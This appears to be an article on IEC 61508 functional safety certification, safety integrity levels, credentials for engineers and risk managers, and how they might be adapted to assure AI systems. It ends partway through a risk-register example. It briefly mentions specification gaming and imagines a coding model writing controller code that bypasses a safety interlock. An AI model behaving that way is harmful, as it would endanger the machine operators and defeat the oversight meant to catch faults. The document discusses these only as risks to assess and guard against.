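# Functional safety certification and risk-management training as a model for assuring AI systems

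## What functional safety is and what its certificates certify

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when people need them. One example is a heat sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings burn. Heat-resistant insulation in the same motor may deal with the same danger, but it is not functional safety (IEC, 2004).

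The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical engineering, including IEC 61508, the foundation of functional safety. Training courses, examinations, independent assessors and certificates have developed around this standard. Standards committees are now working out how far these arrangements can cover AI systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data.

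### One machine and its emergency stop

The main example in IEC's guide is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts to clean the blade. With an emergency-stop button beside the cover, the machine illustrates most of the vocabulary. The equipment under control is what does the work and creates the danger, in this case the motor and its blade. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a hand close to the turning blade. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. In the safe state, the blade is at rest and the motor has no power.

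A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to its safe state or keeps it there. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. On the blade machine, pressing the button cuts the motor's power and applies the brake, and lifting the cover does the same. The safety-related system is everything that must work for this to happen, from the switch through the wiring to the brake.

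Engineers need to specify what each safety function must do and how dependable it must be. They work out what it must do by studying the hazard. On the blade machine, analysis might show that the brake has to act once the cover has risen 5 millimetres, and that the blade has to stop within one second. How dependable the function must be depends on the risk, which is higher if the injury could be an amputation rather than a bruise, or if operators lift the cover many times a day rather than every other month. In its example, IEC settles on SIL 2, the second of four grades called safety integrity levels. The guide also ranks functional safety behind better design, so removing a hazard comes before adding a system to protect people from it.

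"Safe" has a narrower meaning in functional safety than in ordinary speech. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and ties acceptability to the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this definition would make German roads safe, and every other country's too, since Germans kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on their roads. His objection has force because the definition doesn't specify who decides which risks are acceptable. It also helps in interpreting a certificate, since every statement of conformity depends on a level of risk that somebody chose to tolerate.

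### Random and systematic failures

An emergency stop can fail because a part breaks. Metal fatigues, contacts weld together and insulation decays at different speeds even in identical parts, so nobody can predict when a particular part will fail. These are called random failures, and a manufacturer can measure their rate by tracking thousands of identical parts and counting how many fail per million hours.

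Suppose that the contactor, the heavy switch that cuts the motor's power, sticks closed on average once in a million hours, and that nobody notices until the yearly test. A year has 8,760 hours, and a contactor that sticks during the year will have been stuck for half of it, on average, by the time of the test. The probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the contactor is stuck when someone presses the button, is therefore about 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044. Testing every six months would halve the PFD.

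The stop can also fail with every part intact. For example, the programmer may have made the controller ignore the button during the cleaning cycle, or the specification may never have mentioned that cycle. Such a failure is systematic, meaning that it comes from a mistake in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. The ILO Encyclopaedia article *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written while IEC 61508 was still a draft, notes that reliability figures such as the mean time between failures usually cover only random failures.

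The classical theory has no rate for systematic failures because they don't result from wear. How often the faulty stop fails an operator depends on how often someone presses the button during cleaning, which is a property of the factory rather than the part. Engineers also can't average failures across many copies, because every copy contains the same mistake and correcting it produces a different system. One can argue that systematic failures still have a probability because the circumstances that trigger them arrive unpredictably. Some engineers test software statistically on that basis, but *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes such techniques as controversial for safety-related software. Without an accepted way to measure systematic failures, the profession has relied on prescribed methods of working.

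Mistakes of this kind are common. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents involving control systems and sorted them by the stage at which the primary cause arose. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) reports that 44% arose in specification, 15% in design and implementation, 6% in installation and commissioning, 15% in operation and maintenance, and 20% in changes made after commissioning. The sample is small (44% is 15 incidents), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Even so, nearly two thirds of the causes were in place before the system entered service, and better hardware would not have corrected the wrong specifications among them.

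### The standard and its lifecycle

Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. In the 1980s computers began to take over safety functions from hardwired relays, and the early experience was poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia article lists badly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements, weak checking of software, documents that did not match the plant, and justified doubts about the competence of the people involved. HSE published guidelines on programmable electronics in 1987, and a German draft standard followed in 1990. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) outlined a draft international standard, then numbered IEC 1508, that dealt with random and systematic faults together.

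IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in stages between 1998 and 2000. The second, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third. National committees received a first draft for comment in October 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). They voted on a revised draft in the spring of 2025, and a further vote closed on 13 November 2026. The entry for Part 1 (IEC, 2026) still shows the third edition as in development. The changes it lists include more detailed requirements on competence, new requirements on the independence of those who check the work, and a clarified scope for AI.

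The standard has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 the requirements for the safety-related system and its hardware, Part 3 the requirements for software, and Part 4 the definitions. Part 5 gives example methods for choosing a safety integrity level, Part 6 gives guidance on applying Parts 2 and 3, and Part 7 surveys techniques. Standards writers distinguish normative text, which anyone claiming conformity must fulfil, from informative text, which only advises. The distinction matters less outside the profession because, as Ladkin notes, courts take both as evidence of how engineers think things should be done.

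What holds the parts together is the safety lifecycle, an ordered series of phases from first idea to scrapyard. The 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC (2025), contains sixteen. Applied to the blade machine, they run as follows:

1. Concept: the engineers learn what the machine does and where it will stand.
2. Overall scope: they fix the boundaries of the analysis, for example whether it includes cleaning.
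3. Hazard and risk analysis: they identify the hand near the blade and estimate the risk.
4. Overall safety requirements: they state that the blade must stop before a hand can reach it.
5. Allocation: they divide the work of reducing risk between the electronic stop and other measures.
6. Planning of operation and maintenance: they decide how often someone must test the brake.
7. Planning of safety validation: they decide how to show that the finished machine meets its requirements.
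8. Planning of installation and commissioning.
9. Safety requirements specification for the electronic system: they write down the 5 millimetres, the one second and SIL 2.
10. Realisation: they design and build the hardware and write the software.
11. Other risk reduction measures: they specify and make the non-electronic protection, such as the solid cover.
12. Installation and commissioning.
13. Safety validation: they lift the cover on the installed machine and time the blade.
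14. Operation, maintenance and repair.
15. Modification and retrofit: if the owner fits a heavier blade, the engineers return to the earliest phase that the change affects.
16. Decommissioning or disposal.

Verification and functional safety assessment take place throughout these phases. Verification checks that each phase has produced what it should, while functional safety assessment is an independent judgement of whether the work has achieved functional safety. Ladkin observes that developers revisit the requirements many times, but that anyone who claims to follow the standard must still be able to divide the work into these phases and document the division. An auditor can then identify any activity the developers skipped.

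IEC 61508 is deliberately general, and many engineers know it only through a standard for their own industry. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, IEC 62061 covers machinery, IEC 61513 covers nuclear power, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. These standards adapt both the requirements and the vocabulary. ISO 26262, for example, grades car functions from ASIL A to ASIL D instead of SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC 61508 applies directly where no sector standard exists, and suppliers use it for parts they sell to several industries.

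The legal weight of IEC 61508 differs between Britain and the European Union. HSE uses the standard to judge whether a company has met its duty under British law to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it creates no automatic presumption that a product meets EU law.

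### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level specifies how dependable a safety function must be. The scale has two versions, depending on how often the function is needed. An emergency stop that someone presses once in several years operates in what the standard calls low demand mode, which covers functions needed at most once a year. Engineers rate these by their average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The interlock on a cover that operators lift every day operates in high demand mode. For that mode, and for functions that keep equipment safe continuously, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

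| Level | Low demand: average PFD | Low demand: factor by which risk falls | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

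The factor in the third column is one divided by the PFD. IEC gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing prevented it. A function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, lengthens that interval to about 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe. The two scales are consistent because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function with a PFD of 0.01 and one demand a year fails dangerously about once in a million hours.

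The contactor's PFD of 0.0044 falls in the SIL 2 band, but that does not make the emergency stop a SIL 2 function, because the button, the wiring and the brake add their own chances of failure. The calculation also leaves out systematic failures, which were the reason for introducing the levels. Each SIL therefore also sets requirements for development, with stricter techniques for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing at higher levels.

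The second edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it allows a developer who has met all its requirements to claim that the function achieves its target number. That number rests on failure data for the hardware, but for the software it rests on the belief that people who work in the prescribed way make few enough dangerous mistakes. IEC supports that belief with practical experience and judgement, without a measured relation between technique and failure rate. A "SIL 3" label on software therefore mainly describes how people developed it.

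IEC also limits the reliability that anyone may claim for a single safety-related system to a PFD of 0.00001, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). It regards these limits as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, but allows that simple ones may do better.

### Three kinds of certificate

IEC writes the standard but does not certify compliance with it. Independent companies, including exida and the German TÜV organisations, certify products, management systems and people.

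A product certificate covers an item such as a sensor, a relay or a programmable controller. The certifier examines the item's failure data and the manufacturer's development process. It is easy to read too much into such a certificate, because a SIL belongs to a complete safety function. The draft third edition notes that applying the standard to one part yields no final SIL for that part. A relay can instead have a failure rate and a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 that expresses confidence in how well its makers avoided mistakes. "SIL 3 certified" on a relay means that it is fit for use in a SIL 3 function if the buyer observes the conditions in its safety manual, but the machine it is wired into can still be dangerous.

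A management-system certificate covers an organisation. The auditor checks whether the company has procedures for each lifecycle phase, assigns responsibilities, keeps records, assesses competence and controls changes. The auditor also samples projects to see whether staff follow the procedures. The certificate is evidence that the company can do the work properly, but it does not cover any particular product.

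A personal certificate records that someone has met a certifier's conditions, usually a course, an examination and some years of experience. It is better evidence of what the person knew on the day of the examination than of the quality of their later work.

The value of all three kinds of certificate depends on the certifier, and accreditation is the system for checking certifiers. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany or ANAB in the United States, reviews a certifier's competence, impartiality and procedures, watches the certifier's assessors at work, and reassesses it periodically. It assesses certifiers of products against ISO/IEC 17065, certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of people against ISO/IEC 17024. The accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and evaluate one another.

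Accreditation always has a scope, which is a published list of the standards and activities that the accreditor has examined. A certifier accredited for machinery controllers may have no accreditation for the certificates it issues to individuals, and may issue them anyway. A buyer has to look up the scope to find out whether accreditation covers a particular certificate. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't require a certificate or an accredited certifier.

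### Why learned components cause trouble

Suppose the maker of the blade machine replaces the cover switch with a camera and a neural network that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on example images. The switch's requirement fit in one sentence, and an engineer could check it with a ruler and a stopwatch. But no one can write an equally complete description of what a hand looks like in every glove, posture and light. The training images replace part of the specification, and whatever they leave out is missing from the requirements too.

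Inspection has a similar problem. A reviewer can read a conventional program and trace each line back to a requirement, but a trained network consists of a great many numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule about hands. Ladkin concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle such "black box" software. He exempts most symbolic AI, an older kind that works by explicit logical rules and can mostly be checked by ordinary methods. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German occupational safety researchers, similarly concludes that deep learning systems are too complex for anyone to describe in full and that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on them.

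The camera's mistakes are systematic failures. If the network misses a hand in a grey glove, it will miss the same image every time, even if all the hardware is working. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the sensors had detected her, but the software's classification of her kept changing during the last five seconds. In that account no component had worn out, so a calculation from component failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

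Certification of a learned component therefore depends almost entirely on the convention that links prescribed methods to a target number. The support for that convention comes from decades of experience with software that people specified and wrote. Experience with training data and neural networks in safety functions is much shorter, and there is still little basis for saying which training methods would justify which SIL.

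The third edition only partly addresses the problem. Following the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the draft of Part 1 sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies to class I, which existing functional safety methods can handle. It also applies to class II, with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, where no adequate methods are known, IEC notes only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The software part gains a separate annex on data-driven systems, according to its entry in IEC (2026), but the annex contains guidance rather than requirements.

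The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, cannot complete even the first two phases of the lifecycle. Customers may use the model for almost anything, and the equipment under control does not exist until somebody builds the model into a particular product. The camera, by contrast, has a machine, a known hazard and an obvious safe state.

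## Training and certifying the people who do the work

IEC 61508 covers the competence of everyone who works on a safety-related system, from the engineer who specifies the emergency stop to the technician who tests its brake. The first edition advised that people "should have the appropriate training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications" for their duties. A draft of the second edition made this mandatory, according to *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which the British regulator HSE issued with the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the British Computer Society.

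The standard ties competence to the task. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* point out that someone who installs a pressure transmitter has to be able to install it properly but doesn't have to be an expert in functional safety. The standard doesn't specify how an employer should define or assess competence. In *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, Generowicz (2013) identifies this gap and argues that the well-known certificates don't fill it because they indicate only training and knowledge.

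HSE sets out a procedure for assessing competence. The employer lists the work activities, groups them into roles, sets criteria for each role and compares each person's evidence with the criteria. In HSE's example, an experienced designer of controller software has programmed sequence control for a car plant but has no expertise in shutdown systems. If a shortfall like this is minor, the employer can assign the person to a very similar role with closer supervision. HSE warns that some skills transfer better than others. Wiring from a diagram is much the same everywhere, but someone who writes engine-management software may not know how a suspension system fails. They need that knowledge to be fully competent to program one.

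Many British companies use competence criteria that the IET first published in 1999. The criteria have twelve units, from corporate management to maintenance, and three levels: supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert. I&E Systems, the Australian consultancy where Generowicz works, has used them since 2004. Its engineers claim competences, and an assessor checks the claims against documents from their projects. People who still need supervision may not approve finished work.

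Under such a scheme, a company assesses people on real work, but customers can't easily compare its assessments with another company's. A company that contracts out safety work still has to judge the contractor's competence, and HSE's *Why is competence important?* advises keeping enough knowledge in-house to do so. Personal certificates give buyers and employers a common reference for judging competence.

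### The FS Engineer certificate

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, started its personal certification programme in 2004. By 2013 the number of its FS Engineers was growing much faster than the number of people with rival qualifications.

According to its *FS Engineer* page, TÜV Rheinland requires candidates to have at least three years of practical experience in functional safety and an engineering degree. In two of the six subject areas, both mainly about process plants, an employer's letter confirming engineer-level responsibilities can replace the degree. Nobody can earn a first certificate by examination alone. People with less than three years of experience may take the course and the examination, but they receive the certificate only once they have completed the three years.

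The company doesn't teach the courses. Independent providers write their own material and examinations, and TÜV Rheinland checks both against the standards, then reviews each candidate's results and eligibility. One provider is the automation manufacturer Rockwell Automation. Rockwell Automation's *Functional Safety for Machinery Engineer Certification (TÜV Rheinland)* takes four and a half days:

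- Day 1: legal requirements, risk analysis, electrical safety and safety devices.
- Day 2: the safety functions of machines, with circuits and examples.
- Day 3: ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls.
- Day 4: IEC 62061 and the calculations under both standards.
- Day 5: a four-hour examination with a pass mark of 70%.

Students bring printed copies of the standards to the course. It prepares them well for the blade machine with its original switch, because they learn to specify the interlock and to calculate whether the switch, controller and brake are dependable enough together. The agenda has no session on machine-learned components.

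The provider sets the price of the first course. The certificate lasts five years. The first renewal extends it by another five years without an examination. For this, the holder sends TÜV Rheinland €400, a letter from an employer or customer confirming continuous work in the field, and a form describing the projects of the past five years. The second renewal lasts ten years, and the holder must pass the examination again and document continued project work. The examination costs €500 and the new certificate €600. TÜV Rheinland recommends repeating the course but doesn't require it.

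Over twenty years, a holder therefore sits two examinations and pays about €1,500 in renewal fees. The employer's letter used for the first renewal shows that the holder has stayed in the profession, but it is weak evidence of how good their work was. The last interval is also long for a changing field. An engineer whose second renewal starts in December 2026 will remain certified until 2036, long after the third edition of IEC 61508 is due.

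The next level, FS Expert, requires ten years of experience, an FS Engineer certificate and participation in standards or institute committees, according to TÜV Rheinland. When Generowicz compared the schemes, candidates for this level had to develop a complete FS Engineer course and its examination instead of taking an exam themselves.

### CFSE, CFSP and the TÜV SÜD levels

The main rival scheme offers two credentials. The Certified Functional Safety Professional (CFSP) is for people who carry out lifecycle work, and the Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) is for those who lead and review it. Engineers from exida and TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, developed the CFSE in 2000, and exida administers both credentials. Candidates may prepare without taking a course.

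exida described the following requirements in 2015. The CFSP requires two years of experience, part of which can come from education. Its four-hour examination has 40 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and ten short-answer questions worth two points each, with a pass mark of 80%. The CFSE requires ten years of experience, or seven with an engineering degree. Candidates spend four hours on short answers and a case study, then two hours on 50 multiple-choice questions. Each part is worth 50 points, and candidates need at least 35 on the written part, 30 on the multiple-choice part and 80 in total.

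Two graders mark each paper, which identifies the candidate only by number. Neither may have trained the candidate or supervised the examination, and a third grader steps in if they disagree on whether the candidate passed. exida argues that a trainer who also marks the examination has a conflict of interest, because a high pass rate helps sell courses. exida has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is sound, and it applies to any scheme in which course providers write their own examinations, even if a certifier reviews them.

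Generowicz, who holds TÜV Rheinland's expert certificate, attributes the difference between the CFSE and TÜV Rheinland schemes to philosophy. The CFSE scheme tests candidates against a fixed benchmark of one correct way to apply the standards. TÜV Rheinland accepts that many questions have several defensible answers, so it has insisted on classroom debate. The second approach suits learned components better, since engineers don't yet agree on what it would look like to apply the standards to them correctly. Blind marking by people who didn't teach the candidate would work with either approach.

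TÜV SÜD also issues certificates through training companies. One of them, Risknowlogy, teaches *IEC 61508 Certification Training*, a course of about 30 hours that covers management, hazard analysis, hardware, software and operation. It ends with an online examination, which candidates who fail can retake for free. Those who pass can order a TÜV SÜD certificate as an Engineer or Professional. Risknowlogy's course on the process-industry standard also offers upgrades to Professional, Expert or Master, which require case studies, references and an interview. The upgrades come closer to assessing competence because an interviewer can ask why the candidate made a particular decision.

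### Credentials in risk management

A second group of credentials covers risks to investments, projects and organisations. People who hold them often sit on the committees that decide whether a company should adopt an AI system, but few have had to show that a machine stops in time.

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) awards the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) credential. According to GARP's *FRM Certification*, candidates must pass two multiple-choice examinations, of 100 and 80 questions, and show two years of relevant work. The first examination covers statistics, financial markets and valuation models, and the second covers market, credit, operational and liquidity risk. Candidates typically study for about 240 hours, several times the length of an FS Engineer course, and fees start at $1,000. According to GARP's *Continuing Professional Development (CPD)*, holders are expected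 to earn 40 credits of further education every two years, although elsewhere GARP only "strongly encourages" them to take part.

The Project Management Institute (PMI) offers the PMI-RMP certification to people who manage risks to a project's cost, schedule and quality. Depending on their education, candidates need between one and three years of experience within the past five, plus 30 or 40 hours of instruction, according to Course Report's *Risk Management Professional (PMI-RMP)*. The exam has 115 questions and lasts 150 minutes. Identifying and analysing risks make up 46% of its content and responding to them only 13% (Chen, 2026, *PMI-RMP 2026*). Holders must earn 30 units of professional development every three years (OnlinePMCourses, 2025).

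RIMS, a society of corporate risk managers, offers a certificate called the RIMS-CRMP. The experience required ranges from none for final-year students of risk management to six years for people without a degree, according to RIMS. The examination has 120 questions, lasts two hours and has a pass mark of 71%. An updated version, with a new task on managing decision-support tools, replaces the current one on 4 January 2027. The certificate is valid for two years.

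Training companies also sell courses on ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk. ISO does not certify anyone, so the value of a certificate from one of these courses depends on who wrote the course and marked the exam.

| Credential | Technical depth | Required experience | Testing of judgement | Expiry or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Engineer | Standards, design and failure calculations in one application area | 3 years in functional safety | Written examination set by the course provider | Expires after 5 years unless renewed |
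| CFSP | Lifecycle work under the safety standards | 2 years, partly through education | Ten short answers, the rest multiple choice | Scheme follows ISO/IEC 17024, which requires a withdrawal procedure |
| CFSE | As CFSP, at the level of leading and reviewing | 10 years, fewer with a degree | Short answers and a case study for half the marks | As CFSP |
| FRM | Statistics and financial models | 2 years | Multiple choice only | Conduct rules, but no public list of disciplined holders |
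| PMI-RMP | Methods for project risk | 1 to 3 years | Multiple choice only | Requires 30 development units every 3 years |
| RIMS-CRMP | Methods for organisation-wide risk | None to 6 years | 120 questions in two hours | Expires after 2 years; ISO/IEC 17024 requires a withdrawal procedure |

A certificate that expires removes people who stop practising, while withdrawal lets the certifier act against someone who does dangerous work. RIMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the American National Standards Institute has accredited the RIMS-CRMP under ISO/IEC 17024. GARP's *Code of Conduct* forbids dishonesty and misrepresentation. But the *Financial Risk Manager (FRM)* entry from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists neither a complaint process for investors nor a published record of disciplined holders. An outsider therefore has little chance of finding out whether anyone enforces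 the code.

### Courses on AI

Functional safety and risk-management training both now include courses on AI. In functional safety, the inspection company SGS teaches a three-day course, *Safety for Artificial Intelligence AI2*, for people who already know the car standard ISO 26262. The first day covers the basics of AI and the relevant standards. The second covers the processes in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles. The third covers testing, development tools and certification, and includes a one-hour online exam. The course suits an engineer who needs an overview, but it deals only with vehicles and leaves very little time for testing, the hardest part of the work.

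ISO 21448, one of the standards in that course, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sun. TÜV NORD's *Guideline for the Certification Scheme of Persons* sets out an examination and recertification rules for SOTIF experts. This subject is close to the central difficulty of learned components, but it again covers only road vehicles.

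The most complete syllabus is for the *Data Scientist Specialized in Assuring Safety* certificate from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The certificate is open to both safety engineers and data scientists. The examination covers integrity levels, deep neural networks, standards, data quality, and measures for specifying, designing, testing and analysing AI components. It also covers assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has a required property such as safety. Fraunhofer describes much of this content as an overview, and its listing includes neither language models nor a practical examination of a trained network. Fraunhofer certifies "according to ISO 17024" but places the certificate in its non-accredited area, so no accreditation body vouches for it.

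The courses from the risk-management side concentrate on governance. GARP's *RAI Certificate* (Risk and AI) costs from $400 and takes an estimated 100 to 130 hours of study. The examination has 80 multiple-choice questions on AI methods, risks, ethics and the governance of data and models. GARP tells holders not to call themselves "RAI-certified". GARP's *RAI FAQs* state that candidates need no work experience or programming, and that the examination does not cover the optional case studies. Those cases concern lending, investment and economic forecasting, so a holder may never have considered the consequences when a neural network fails to detect a person's hand.

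Other professional bodies have followed. *Attaining the AI Risk Management Certificate* describes a multiple-choice examination on threats, ethics, regulation and governance from PRMIA, another association of risk managers. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a credential in AI risk called AAIR. Candidates must already hold one of 25 other credentials, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells competing certificates. The AAIR syllabus follows an AI system from data intake to the model's retirement, which resembles the safety lifecycle. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a credential in AI governance that concentrates on law, policy and oversight. These credentials prepare people to run a company's controls on AI, but the listed subjects don't include assigning a SIL or judging whether a guard would stop a machine.

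### Evidence that certified people build safer systems

The evidence that certifying engineers reduces mistakes is limited and indirect. Generowicz cites a count of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012, at least 90% of which involved several systematic failures rather than random breakdowns alone. This supports the view that competence matters, but the count doesn't compare certified engineers with others.

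Examinations may not reduce the most important errors. Generowicz lists what an examination can test, including knowledge of the standards, SIL assessment and PFD calculation. He also lists abilities it can't practicably test, including writing robust software, inspecting it, interpreting failure data, judging the effect of a change and drawing up a complete safety requirements specification. If he is right, examinations are weakest on specification and change, where most of the incidents in HSE's study began.

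He may be too pessimistic about examinations. A case study can give the candidate a defective specification and ask what is missing, which tests at least part of the ability. His objection about management is harder to answer. He thinks the underlying problems are mostly organisational, yet the courses train almost only engineers. An FS Engineer who finds a missing requirement can't do much about it if the manager has already promised a delivery date.

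A direct test would compare the dangerous faults that independent assessors find in projects led by certified and uncertified engineers. It would have to match the projects by SIL, budget and industry, because companies that pay for certificates probably also spend more on reviews.

### The gap between safety engineers and AI researchers

Well-trained safety engineers can't help if they don't work on AI. A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and campaigns about the risks of advanced AI has publicly asked why so few colleagues take part in AI safety. In this engineer's account, nuclear power and aviation learned to assume that complex systems fail in ways individual designers can't foresee, so they require explicit safety cases, independent challenge, competence frameworks and legal accountability. Frontier AI companies rely mainly on benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate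 attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and policies they publish themselves.

The engineer also sees the same failure in both fields, where a system satisfies the wording of a requirement but defeats its purpose. People who write requirements for autonomous vehicles have to anticipate this failure, which AI researchers call specification gaming. The engineer offers three possible explanations for the profession's absence: its methods may not scale to advanced AI, safety engineers may have explained them badly, or AI companies may equate safety with measuring capabilities. The post had drawn no replies, so nobody had debated these explanations.

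The account is based on personal experience and doesn't count how many safety engineers AI companies employ. It also concedes that many safety professionals assume their frameworks will transfer to AI unchanged, or refuse to take AI risk seriously. *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, gives that criticism some support. Its writer knew one or perhaps two people working on AI standards who had any experience with AI before they started, and compared this to giving advice on building compilers without knowing how to parse a language.

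The separation isn't complete. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay based on a talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference 2026, presents safety as a property of whole systems and argues that disasters never have a single root cause. Both ideas are familiar to safety engineers. But the problem HSE described with its engine programmer remains. A safety engineer may not know how a neural network fails, and a machine-learning researcher may not know how a press or a chemical plant fails, so neither is fully competent to assess a press with a neural network in it.

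### A syllabus and examination for an AI safety assessor

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) divides the competence an assessor needs into technical skills, knowledge and behaviour. Behaviour includes forming a judgement, resisting improper influence and noticing threats to independence. The group doesn't expect assessors to be able to perform every task they assess, and it allows the members of a team to have the required competence between them.

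A syllabus for AI could keep this structure and add what the existing courses leave out:

1. **Functional safety.** Hazard analysis, the lifecycle, safety integrity levels and random and systematic failures. Holders of an FS Engineer or CFSP certificate could skip this part.
2. **Machine learning.** Candidates train a small network themselves, remove one kind of example from its data and observe which mistakes appear. Reading about the effect is a poor substitute for causing it.
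3. **Requirements and data.** Candidates compare a dataset with the conditions in which the machine will work and identify what is missing.
4. **Test evidence.** What a test result supports, and how overlap between training and test data undermines it.
5. **Architecture.** Which component brings the machine to a safe state if the network is wrong, and whether both depend on the same camera.
6. **Change.** When retraining or a supplier's update invalidates earlier evidence.
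7. **Assessment.** Planning, interviewing, reviewing a safety case, writing findings and refusing approval.

The examination could use the blade machine with its camera. The candidate receives a file of about 100 pages, in which the examiners have planted several faults, and has two days to recommend approval, approval with restrictions, or rejection. The requirement is only that the camera must detect "a hand near the blade", without the distance and stopping time that the original switch had to meet. The developer reports that the network found the hand in 99.9% of test images and claims SIL 2, because a miss rate of 0.001 falls in the SIL 2 band of the low-demand scale. That scale doesn't apply, because operators clean the blade every day. The test images also come from the same video recordings as the training images.

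Other faults show up only when someone compares documents. The purchasing records show that the factory now issues grey gloves, which appear nowhere in the training data. The version number in the test report is older than the one on the machine, because someone retrained the network after the test.

On the second day the candidate interviews two people who play the developer and the project manager. The manager mentions that the customer expects delivery on Friday and asks for provisional approval. This tests the behaviour that the ISA Working Group describes, which multiple-choice questions cannot assess. In a second, shorter task, a supplier wants a statement that its language model is "safe for industrial use". The candidate should decline and ask what equipment the model will control, what harm it could cause and what the safe state would be. This task tests the willingness to point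 out one's own limits, which HSE counts as part of competence.

Two graders who haven't taught the candidate would mark the report blind, as in the CFSE scheme. They would give marks for each fault found, for the reasoning about its severity and for a workable correction, and deduct marks for invented faults. A candidate who approved the retrained network based on the old test report would fail, whatever their total score.

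Such an examination would cost far more than one with 80 multiple-choice questions, and it could cover only the kinds of fault that its writers had thought of. Candidates should therefore also complete several real assessments under supervision before receiving the certificate. While methods are changing this quickly, it would be sensible for the certificate to last two years, with a new file to assess at each renewal. Customers and regulators would also need a way to complain about a bad assessment, so that the certifier could withdraw a certificate before it expired.

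## Setting up risk management in a company that builds AI

An assessor can judge a company's risk decisions only if the company has recorded who made them, on what evidence and within what limits. Many risk-management courses teach a process for this from ISO 31000, a general standard. The current edition dates from 2018, and a ballot on a committee draft of its replacement opened on 7 January 2026, according to ISO (2026).

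### The process in ISO 31000

Suppose a company is preparing to release a language model that writes code, and expects some customers to use it to program industrial controllers like the one on the blade machine. Its staff first decide which model and which uses the work covers (the scope), and how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it (the criteria). Next they identify what could go wrong. For example, the model might write a program that ignores the cover switch during cleaning.

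Staff estimate how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, then compare the estimate with the risk criteria. If the risk is too high, they treat it, for instance by blocking unsafe code. They then reassess the risk and repeat the cycle until the risk is acceptable, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Monitoring and reporting continue throughout, because customers may start using the model in ways nobody considered at the beginning.

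Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take to reach its goals. Managers apply it by setting a limit, often called a risk tolerance, for each risk. The risk owner is the person responsible for keeping a risk within its limit, and therefore needs the authority to delay a release. A risk register lists the risks, their owners and the measures against them. A key risk indicator is a measurement, such as the share of test programs that bypass a safety interlock, that gives early warning of a growing risk.

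Companies commonly divide responsibility for managing risk into three lines. In an AI company, the first line is the managers and engineers who take the risks by building and releasing the model. The second line is risk specialists who set the methods, check the estimates and challenge decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who examine the work of the other two and report to the board so that executives can't suppress criticism of their own decisions.

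### A register entry for a model release

A complete entry for the coding model could look like this, with fictional figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model writes controller code that bypasses a safety interlock, a customer installs it, and someone suffers a serious injury |
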